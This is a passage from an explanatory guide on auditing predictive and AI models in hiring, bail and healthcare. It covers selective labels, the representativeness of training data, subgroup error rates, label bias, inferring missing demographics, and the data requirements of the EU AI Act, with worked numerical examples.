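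Even a small difference in working conditions can change how a model compares with people. Yale Scientific describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants who learned immediately whether each answer was right adjusted their predictions to the low rate of violent crime. Those who got no feedback kept overestimating it, and the algorithm substantially outperformed them. Judges deciding on bail rarely find out what happened, so the version without feedback is closer to their work.

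### When nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done

Suppose recruiters hire 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 130 of the 200 (65%) succeed in the job. The model would also have picked 200 applicants, but the recruiters hired only 80 of them.

| | Applicants | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by both | 80 | 64 |
| Picked by the recruiters only | 120 | 66 |
| Picked by the model only | 120 | Unknown |
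| Picked by neither | 680 | Unknown |

This is the selective labels problem. The model's success rate could be anywhere from 32% (64 out of 200), if all 120 applicants whom only the model picked would have failed, to 92% (184 out of 200), if all of them would have succeeded. The recruiters' 65% is well within that range, so an auditor cannot tell from the records whether the model or the recruiters chose better.

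The model and the recruiters both picked the same 80 people, so the comparison depends entirely on the 120 others that each picked. The recruiters' 120 had a success rate of 55%, so the model did better only if more than 66 of its own 120 would have succeeded. A vendor might cite the 80% success rate among the model's picks with known outcomes (64 of 80), but those are the 80 people the recruiters also picked, so their success can't be credited to the model alone.

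Recruiters may have rejected those people for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a rude phone call. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to misleading evaluations. Some developers avoid the question by counting everyone the company rejected as a failure. Li and colleagues refused to do this because it confuses a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. In the example, counting the 120 as failures would set the model's success rate at 32% without any evidence about them.

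### Narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is to accept some of the disputed applicants at random. Suppose the employer holds a lottery among the 120 and hires 30, of whom 18 (60%) succeed. The model's estimated overall success rate is then about 68%. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 77%, which includes the recruiters' 65%. The method also assumes that the 30 are treated like other new employees, so their managers should not know who came in by lottery. Random acceptance is practical for interviews, where a mistake wastes an hour or two, but it is expensive for loans, and a court could hardly use it to release defendants.

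It is cheaper to infer the missing outcomes from similar people whom the recruiters hired. The auditor usually does this by weighting, so if recruiters hire one in ten applicants with a certain background, each one hired counts as ten. This assumes that the recruiters did not act on anything relevant that is missing from the data, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because experts reject some kinds of case every time, leaving no outcomes to learn from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both assumptions to produce a single estimate. Where decision-makers may have known more than the records show, it gives a range instead, and only for some measures of error.

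Auditors can also compare the model with recruiters by using differences in how lenient the recruiters are. Suppose the employer randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each recruiter, and a lenient recruiter hires 300 while a strict one hires 200. The auditor takes the lenient recruiter's 300 hires and removes the 100 with the lowest model scores. If 140 of the remaining 200 succeeded, the success rate is 70%, compared with, say, 65% for the strict recruiter's 200. This method, called contraction, uses only known outcomes, but it depends on the assignment being truly random. The 70% also reflects the lenient recruiter's choices as well as the model's, so some of the gain may be due to that recruiter's good judgement. Nor can the auditor credit the model with good applicants whom the lenient recruiter turned away.

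If none of this is possible, the auditor can publish bounds and the assumptions behind them. It may be reasonable to assume that the model's 120 would have succeeded no more often than the 80 whom the recruiters also liked. This lowers the model's maximum success rate from 92% to 80%. Assuming that at least 40% of the 120 would have succeeded raises its minimum from 32% to 56%, but the auditor would have to justify that assumption.

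A field trial needs fewer assumptions. Before anyone has judged the applicants, the employer randomly assigns each one to a process with or without the model, then compares the results. Trials are slow and expensive, and their results can still be misleading if many applicants drop out of one process or if the staff measuring success know which process each applicant went through.

### Bail decisions in New York

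*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) developed much of this approach for bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and the decision is supposed to depend on what the defendant would do if released. The data show this only for defendants whom judges released.

Using several hundred thousand New York City cases, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model mainly to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court. Cases are assigned to judges largely by chance, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, have the model pick the riskiest of them to jail, and compare the result with the decisions of stricter judges. In one policy simulation, using the model's ranking reduced crime (which here includes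 failing to appear) by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. For this simulation, the researchers also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, so it relies on more assumptions than the comparison with stricter judges.

Kleinberg and colleagues also note that judges may care about outcomes the model does not predict, such as violent crime. In hiring, a recruiter who passes over the applicant most likely to stay may be looking for someone who could later run the team. The auditor should ask recruiters what they are trying to achieve before concluding that they perform worse than the model.

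### Screening résumés at a large company

Li and colleagues applied similar methods to 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The researchers trained a standard model on interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. They also built an exploratory model, which gave extra points to applicants unlike those it had already seen, so that it could learn about them. They then compared both with the recruiters on 39,947 later applications, using three methods:

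- **Known outcomes only.** Among applicants who got an interview, the researchers looked at cases where the standard model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed. The company hired 17–20% of those the standard model preferred and 5–8% of those the recruiters preferred.
- **Weighting.** To cover the people whom recruiters had rejected, the researchers weighted the known outcomes. This gave an estimated hiring rate of 32% for the standard model's picks and 27% for the exploratory model's, against 10% for the recruiters'.
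- **Leniency.** The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Among those who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, applicants with high model scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores.

Random assignment also allowed a check on the weighting. If recruiters were spotting useful signs that the data left out, applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did not. Li and colleagues also found that everyone the models picked had some chance of being picked by a recruiter, an assumption that often fails elsewhere.

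The three methods agree, which makes the finding credible for this company. But success meant being hired, so the models were better at predicting whom the company's own interviewers would choose. It is much less certain whether those people did the job better, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings. The researchers also worked from old records and never put the models into use.

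### Experiments with AI interviewers

The largest of several recent experiments with AI in job interviews took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the experiment received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and the applicant's standardised test score, then decided whom to hire.

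Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that 9.73% of applicants assigned to an AI interviewer received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. About 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job after 30 days, mostly because more of them received offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later, and this figure is the better guide to the quality of each hiring choice. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

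This is strong evidence that an AI can gather useful information for a recruiter, at least for entry-level customer service jobs. It does not show that an AI can judge applicants, since people made all the decisions. The reviews were not blind. The recruiter who conducted a human-led interview also assessed it, which might affect the scores and therefore the offers. In the AI-led interviews, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7%. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

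In the first experiment in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only the résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw the AI's report on the interview. Both groups drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed every shortlisted candidate without knowing which group had chosen them. The pass rate was 46% for candidates chosen with the report and 29% for those chosen without it.

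The estimated difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 34. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job, found a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, which is compatible with no effect. Both estimates are in the same direction, but neither is precise enough to show how large the benefit is. The final interview is also a human judgement, although an independent one, and Aka and colleagues had no data on job performance. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, the company that built the AI interviewer.

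*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing the AI's judgement with people's. The researchers advertised technology jobs in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. Four professional evaluators and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the interviews independently by the same criteria. About a year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see which applicants had a new job or role, had moved from unemployment into work, or held a senior position. They could do this regardless of an applicant's scores, which avoids much of the selective labels problem. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the human scores. The evaluators' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they marked the rest.

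These results call for caution, partly because the AI read only transcripts while the evaluators watched or listened to the recordings. Success on the wider job market also differs from doing well in the advertised job. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the interview platform, so some of the employers who later hired the applicants may have used the same tool. If they did, a high score could have helped cause the success it appeared to predict.

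The auditor should also count everyone who was invited to an interview, not only those who finished it. An AI that judges the applicants who finish better than a recruiter would can still leave the employer with worse hires if the best people have dropped out. Only 40% of the applicants whom Avery and colleagues invited to a recorded interview completed it, while 85% of those not asked for an interview confirmed that they were still interested. Many highly qualified applicants dropped out too. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, about 75% did not complete the AI interview.

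### People alone, the model alone, and people with the model

These studies answer different questions. Li and colleagues compared a model alone with recruiters alone, which matters to an employer that wants to automate the first round of screening. Aka and colleagues compared recruiters who had an AI report with recruiters who did not. An employer that gives its recruiters a score but leaves the decision to them needs this second comparison, even if it already knows how accurate the model is on its own.

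People can make a good model's results worse. Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, and recruiters overrule it on 100. If 40 of those changes are right and 60 are wrong, the number of correct decisions falls to 780. As evidence that this happens in practice, Aka and colleagues cite a study in which managers who overruled a job-test score hired people who left sooner. Recruiters may also rely on the model too much and repeat its mistakes, including biased ones.

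People working with an AI model can also do better than either alone. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied gender balance in candidate lists for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Lists that recruiters compiled by hand were fairer than the AI's, but the fairest came from recruiters who first looked at the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. Recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seemed to fill. Some of the difference in fairness might therefore be due to the kinds of vacancy, a possibility that random assignment would have ruled out.

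*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a randomised Swedish trial that compared radiologists' breast cancer screening with and without an AI system in about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the standard practice. In the other, the AI rated the risk so that one radiologist could read most scans and two could read the riskiest. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

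In a Swedish trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference was not statistically significant. These later cancers are a valuable measure because some of them are cases the radiologists missed, whereas an employer seldom learns anything about the people it rejected. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial supports using this AI with radiologists in the way the Swedish programme did, but it did not test the AI reading scans alone.

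### A sepsis model that did worse than advertised

A model can also be less accurate at a new site than its vendor reported. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sold American hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, meaning that the model would give a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't about four times in five. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

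At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It did flag 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. This figure is the best indication of what the model could add to the doctors' own judgement.

The sepsis model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis, so the model was partly using the judgement of the people it was meant to warn. An evaluation makes the model look more useful than it is if it counts alerts that came after the doctor already suspected sepsis as successes. The auditor should count only predictions made early enough to change what the doctor does.

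Epic objected that the analysis ignored the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported, Epic changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore do not describe the redesigned model. But a hospital that trains the model on its own data creates a new version, and someone has to measure that version's accuracy there.

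### A better average can hide a worse result for some people

Suppose 800 applicants are in group A and 200 are in group B, and recruiters judge 70% of each group correctly. The model judges 80% of group A and 60% of group B correctly. Its overall accuracy is 76%, so it beats the recruiters on average, even though a recruiter is more likely to judge people in group B correctly.

To find this out, the auditor has to compare the model with the recruiters separately in each group, with enough applicants in each. If the model and the recruiters disagree about 80 of group B's 200 applicants, and the recruiters are right about 50 of those and the model about 30, the 10-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.4 points, just small enough to distinguish the difference from chance. With 50 applicants and the same rates, the standard error would be about 8.8 points, and the auditor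 could not tell whether the model was worse than the recruiters for group B.

Selective labels make the problem harder for groups that recruiters have rarely hired, because outcomes are known for few of their members. The standard model that Li and colleagues built roughly tripled the estimated hiring rate among people selected for interview, but it would have reduced the Black and Hispanic share of those selected from 9.4% to 4.2%. The exploratory model would have raised that share to 24.3%, with an estimated hiring rate only five percentage points below the standard model's. An auditor that reported only the hiring rates would have shown that both models did far better than the recruiters, but not that they selected very different people.

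## Checking whether the training data represent the people affected

A model may do worse for one group because it had too few examples of that group to learn from. An auditor who can see the training data, or good records of them, can check this. Many vendors call their data "representative", but this means little unless they explain whom the data represent and in what respect.

### Representative of whom, and in what respect

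The word "representative" has no single technical meaning. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces its use since the late nineteenth century. People have called a sample representative because it matched the population's proportions, included every relevant kind of person, or was drawn at random. Some researchers also use the word for data with equal numbers from each group. These meanings can conflict. If 5% of applicants are deaf, a proportionate sample of 1,000 records includes 50 deaf people, which may be too few for a model to learn how their work histories differ from other people's.

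*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) proposes concepts that an auditor can measure. The two that matter most here are reflection and coverage. A dataset reflects a population if its proportions and averages match the population's. It covers the population if it includes enough of the population's variety, whatever the proportions. To measure reflection, the auditor compares the distribution of the data with that of the population, for example by subtracting each group's share of the applicants from its share of the data. One measure of coverage is entropy, −Σ *s* log *s*, where *s* is each group's share of the data. Entropy is highest when all groups are the same size, so a dataset that is half women and half men gets the top score even if women are 45% of applicants.

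Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested both concepts by predicting the incomes of working Californians from census records. They drew samples of about 31,300 records from a total of about 156,500. Some samples mirrored the state's mix of age, sex and race, while others, the coverage samples, deliberately favoured unusual people. The mirroring samples gave better predictions for Californians overall, with an average squared error about 5% lower than that of one set of coverage samples. But that set reduced the disparity between predictions for white people and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the records, even on a measure that took actual income into account. It also gave better predictions than the mirroring samples in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico).

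The experiment used simple linear models, but it suggests that a vendor selling one model to many employers should aim for coverage. An employer training a model only for its own applicants may do better with data that mirror them.

The auditor also has to choose a reference population to compare the data with. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that their audit company, Eticas, uses US census data as a benchmark for hiring in New York City. They also suspect that some published audits under the city's law used data from elsewhere, because the population breakdowns looked wrong for New York. A census includes children, retired people and many others who would never apply for a given job, so recent applicants are usually a better reference population for a résumé screener. But if the employer's advertisements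 reached few women, data that match its applicants will underrepresent women too. The auditor can deal with this by reporting comparisons with both populations.

Sometimes the make-up of the population is unknown, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can then demonstrate that a sample represents it.

Data can also be out of date, or accurate but still objectionable as a basis for decisions. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures that included the 1870 census. Activists replied that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future. They also argued that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures, an objection that more recent data would not answer.

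### Tracing where the records came from

Once the reference population is fixed, the auditor finds out how each record got into the dataset. A good starting point is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed as a standard set of questions about a dataset. The questions that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote cover why the developer created the dataset, whether it is a sample of something larger, how the developer chose the sample and how anyone verified that it was representative. They would add questions about the target population, the concept of representativeness used and the known limitations.

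Documentation alone is weak evidence that a dataset is representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine learning conference whose guidelines required documentation. All of the papers included some information about how the data were sampled, but about 9% also claimed that the data were representative without giving a reason.

The auditor should therefore follow the records from the source to the training file and count them at each step. Suppose the vendor of the résumé screener exports 12,000 old applications, of which 2,700 (22.5%) are from women. It then deletes 2,000 applications that show a career gap of more than a year, because its software handles them badly, and 1,500 of those are from women. The training file now has 10,000 records, 1,200 of them (12%) from women. Someone who saw only the final file might blame the vendor's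 clients for receiving so few applications from women, when the vendor's cleaning had removed more than half of the women's applications.

The random check for missing applicants also works for training records. Auditors often depend on data from the organization they are auditing, so Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators deter dishonest reporting by re-examining a small share of audited systems in depth, running each system together with its developers and auditors.

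### Comparing groups, alone and in combination

Suppose women make up 45% of the people who now apply through the screener. They make up only 12% of the training data. In a random sample of 10,000 applicants, chance would move the share of women by only about half a percentage point, so it cannot explain a 33-point gap. With so many records, however, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the auditor should report the gap's size as well as its significance.

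The auditor then repeats the comparison for combinations of groups:

| | Training records | Share of training data | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 7,000 | 70% | 42% |
| Men aged 50 or over | 1,800 | 18% | 13% |
| Women under 50 | 1,170 | 11.7% | 33% |
| Women aged 50 or over | 30 | 0.3% | 12% |

The training data include only 30 women aged 50 or over, although these women make up almost one in eight applicants. An auditor who checked age alone would see what looks like a modest shortfall, because people aged 50 or over make up 18.3% of the training data and 25% of applicants. Nearly all the people of that age in the training data are men. If the label records that employers hired three of the 30 women, the model has three examples from which to learn what a successful older woman's application looks like.

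Adding more characteristics soon leaves some combinations with no records. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three regions make 120 combinations. In a file of 10,000 records, that is an average of 83 per combination, and the rarest may have none. No dataset can match its population on every combination, so the auditor has to choose the combinations most likely to matter for the job and the law, preferably before seeing the counts.

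New York City's hiring law lets auditors exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop this rule because it can exclude the people most vulnerable to bias. In their figures, people of two or more races make up about 3.4% of the city, but men and women in this group each fall below 2% when counted separately. Even without the rule, a rate based on a dozen people would be unreliable. For a group that small, an auditor can publish the count and state that there are too few data to support a conclusion.

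### Testing error rates in each group

A shortage of records for a group may not make the model less accurate for that group, so the auditor next compares error rates across groups. A common approach is to set aside some of the records before training and test the model on them. Chasalow and Levy caution that good results on these records show only that the model works for people like those in the original dataset. If the dataset has almost no older women, a random test set drawn from it will also have almost none.

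A test set of 500 records, drawn at random from the vendor's file, would contain about 60 women and 440 men. Suppose the model misjudges 6 of the women (10%) and 22 of the men (5%). The 95% confidence interval for the women's true error rate is roughly 5% to 20%, so the model may be about as accurate for women as for men, or it may misjudge one woman in five. The gap of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test can't establish that the model does worse for women. A report that the auditor "found no significant difference" would also be wrong unless it stated how large a difference the test could have missed.

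The auditor needs about 385 women to estimate a 10% error rate to within about 3 percentage points. The practical solution is to build a separate test set from recent applicants and oversample small groups. The auditor still needs to know these applicants' true outcomes, so the selective labels problem applies to this test too.

### When more data or reweighting helps

If the model makes more mistakes for women, collecting more records from women may or may not help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate a model's errors into variance, bias and noise. Variance is error that comes from which examples the developer happened to collect. Bias, in this technical sense, is error that remains because the type of model cannot fit the true pattern. Noise is error that no model could avoid using only the recorded inputs.

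| Source of a group's extra errors | Typical sign | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Errors keep falling as the developer adds examples | More examples from the group |
| Bias | Errors level off, but a more flexible model makes fewer | A different type of model |
| Noise | Errors level off at about the same rate for every good model | New inputs that explain the outcome better for that group |

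The auditor or the vendor can look for variance by training the model on increasingly large samples and plotting each group's error rate. Chen and colleagues did this with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. They extended the curves and estimated that gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

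They also found that, among managers and executives, the model wrongly put 41% of the women who earned more than $50,000 below that line, compared with 16% of the men. The large gap suggested a missing input. One possible reason was that the available inputs explained less about women's pay in those jobs. If so, a more detailed breakdown of managerial jobs might help more than another thousand records with the same fields. In practice, it is hard to tell noise from bias because nobody knows how well the best possible model would do.

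Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model how much a group gains from its own data and from everyone else's. In slightly simplified notation, they approximate the error for group *g* as

*a* / *n_g*^*p* + *b* / *n*^*q* + *c*

where *n_g* is the number of training records from the group, *n* is the total number of records, and *c* is the error that no amount of data removes. If *a* is close to zero, the group learns as much from other people's records as from its own, and its share hardly matters. If *b* is close to zero, only its own records help.

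Rolf and colleagues also use this formula to find the group shares that minimise average error over the whole population. If only the groups' sizes differ and *p* is 1, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group that makes up 10% of applicants should then make up 25% of the training data. A vendor therefore can't assume that good average accuracy requires neglecting small groups. The exact shares are much less certain. In one experiment, they used pilot samples of 2,500 records per group to recommend a mix for a larger dataset. The recommended share for one group ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which records were in the pilot.

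Reweighting is cheaper than collecting more records. The developer weights each record by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the data. In the example, each woman's record would count 3.75 times (45 divided by 12) and each man's 0.625 times. The weighted totals then match the population, but reweighting adds no new information. For estimating an average, the 10,000 weighted records are only as informative as about 4,900 equally weighted ones. If the vendor also reweights by age, each of the 30 older women counts 40 times, and the whole file is only as informative as about 1,650 equally weighted records. One unusual career among those 30 could have a large effect on how the model scores thousands of applicants.

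In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting and a related method helped most when one group had very few records. Reweighting had little effect on two of their five datasets and increased the errors on a third. Starting with a well-chosen mix of data helped more. They note that after "Gender Shades", companies collected more data on the groups their face-analysis systems had misclassified, and often improved overall accuracy as well.

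### Balanced data with the wrong label

Collecting more records will not help if the label measures the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis, so a developer could follow their advice and still have a model that accurately predicts an unfair outcome.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents the best-known case. American health systems used a commercial model to find patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. The model calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, excluding race. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while the doctors of those between the 55th and 97th percentiles decided whether they should join. The programme was meant for people with the greatest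 health needs, but the model was trained to predict the next year's medical costs.

The researchers had the scores, inputs, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The model was fair when judged by its label, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood pressure and blood sugar tests confirmed the difference, so it is unlikely to result from how doctors record diagnoses.

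The two findings are consistent because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on each Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions.

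The researchers isolated the label's effect by training new models in the same way and on the same patients, but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The mix of patients in the training data did not change, so comparing that mix with the population could not have revealed the problem. The chronic-conditions label was less useful for anyone who mainly wanted to reduce spending, since the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost label.

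Doctors did little to correct this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

An auditor can apply the same test to other models by comparing groups of people who have the same score, using a second measure closer to the model's real purpose. For the résumé screener, whose label is "was hired", that might be sales or length of service among the people hired. If women with a score of 75 go on to sell more than men with the same score, past recruiters probably held women to a higher standard and the model learned it. This evidence is weaker than what Obermeyer and colleagues had, because they could observe the health of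 every patient, while the auditor has outcomes only for people the company hired.

### When the records do not give race or gender

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one, and many companies never ask. Suppose the vendor knows the sex of only 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants in its data, and 720 of those 6,000 (12%) are women. Women would make up 7.2% of the data if the other 4,000 were all men, and 47.2% if they were all women, which is slightly more than their share among applicants. The 12% is correct for the whole file only if women are also 12% of the applicants whose sex is missing.

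The best way to obtain missing demographic data is to ask people for it in a voluntary survey, which the company stores separately from their applications. Failing that, auditors often infer it. They may guess gender from first names, but this works poorly for names used by both men and women and cannot identify non-binary people. For race in the United States, a common method combines surnames with neighbourhoods. Suppose that, among people with a certain surname, 40% are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The method multiplies 0.4 by 3 and 0.6 by 1, giving 1.2 and 0.6. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 1.2 divided by their total, 1.8, or 67%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group.

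Even a small error rate can distort the figures for a small group. If a name-based method gets the gender of 5% of women and 5% of men wrong, it will correctly identify 1,140 of the 1,200 women in the training data but also count 440 of the 8,800 men as women. Women then appear to make up 15.8% of the data instead of 12%, and more than a quarter of the people counted as women are men. If the auditor knows the error rates, for example from a sample of applicants who stated their gender, it can calculate the true share of 12%, but it still won't know which individuals the method got wrong.

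Errors in inferring people's groups also tend to hide gaps in outcomes. The screener in the first example selected 300 of 600 people in group A and 128 of 400 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.64. If the auditor's method assigns a quarter of each group to the other, regardless of who was selected, the apparent selection rates become 46.7% and 38%. The impact ratio rises to 0.81, and the screener appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

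Errors in inferring applicants' race can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is if they are related to selection. For example, Black applicants from mostly white neighbourhoods might be more likely both to get an interview and to be classified as white by the auditor. The audit report should therefore state the method used to infer race, its error rates for similar applicants and how much those errors could change the result. Leaving race out of the model does not avoid the issue because, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out, an input such as the languages an applicant speaks can act as a proxy for race.

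### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to make some of these checks. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people the company intends to use the system on, and take into account where and in what setting it intends to use it. A model trained on applicants in Spain therefore needs further justification before an employer uses it in Finland.

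Article 10 also requires the developer to address where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, which biases they may contain and what is missing. The requirement on what the data measure gives an auditor grounds to question a label such as medical cost. But the article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so an audit criterion has to set one, such as a minimum count for each group in the test data.

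EU data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data, such as race, health or religion, though not sex or age. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing could make it difficult to give the records to an outside auditor, who may instead have to supervise while the company runs the calculations.

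The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would keep the general requirements on data quality. It would move the permission to use sensitive data into a new Article 4a and extend it, under conditions, to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. An auditor should check these conditions in the current consolidated text.

### Building on a general-purpose model

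Many vendors now build on another company's general-purpose model. A vendor might send each résumé to the model with instructions on how to score it, or first fine-tune the model by training it further on the vendor's own examples. Either way, the vendor has probably never seen the text the model originally learned from. The auditor can check the 10,000 fine-tuning records as before, but they are only a small part of what shaped the model. A vendor that only wrote instructions has no training data of its own to check.

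The mix of groups in fine-tuning data may matter less than an auditor would expect. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on medical images and online comments, raising one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether they made up none or all of the fine-tuning data. But for images of skin lesions, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

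Alloula and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how distinctly the original model represents the groups internally. If it represents them similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. But their starting models had already trained on a random part of the same dataset, so even a group with no fine-tuning examples was not entirely new to them. A vendor that can use a model only through its ordinary interface usually can't inspect these internal representations.

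Two laws require developers to publish information about the original training data. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers the types of data, their approximate amounts, the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates and whether the data contain personal information. A vendor that fine-tunes a generative model for public use may have to post one too.

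These summaries can help an auditor spot obvious mismatches. If a model's data came mainly from English-language websites, the auditor has a reason to test it on résumés written in Polish. If the developer collected the data before 2024, the model may not recognise newer qualifications. But neither law requires a breakdown by race, sex or age, or an account of how the data portray each group. A conventional screener that only produces a score may fall outside both laws, since it is neither general-purpose nor generative.

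The auditor therefore has to rely much more on test data when a tool is built on someone else's model. The data should come from the employer's recent applicants and include enough people in each group to measure that group's error rate. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

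## Testing claims about training data the auditor cannot see

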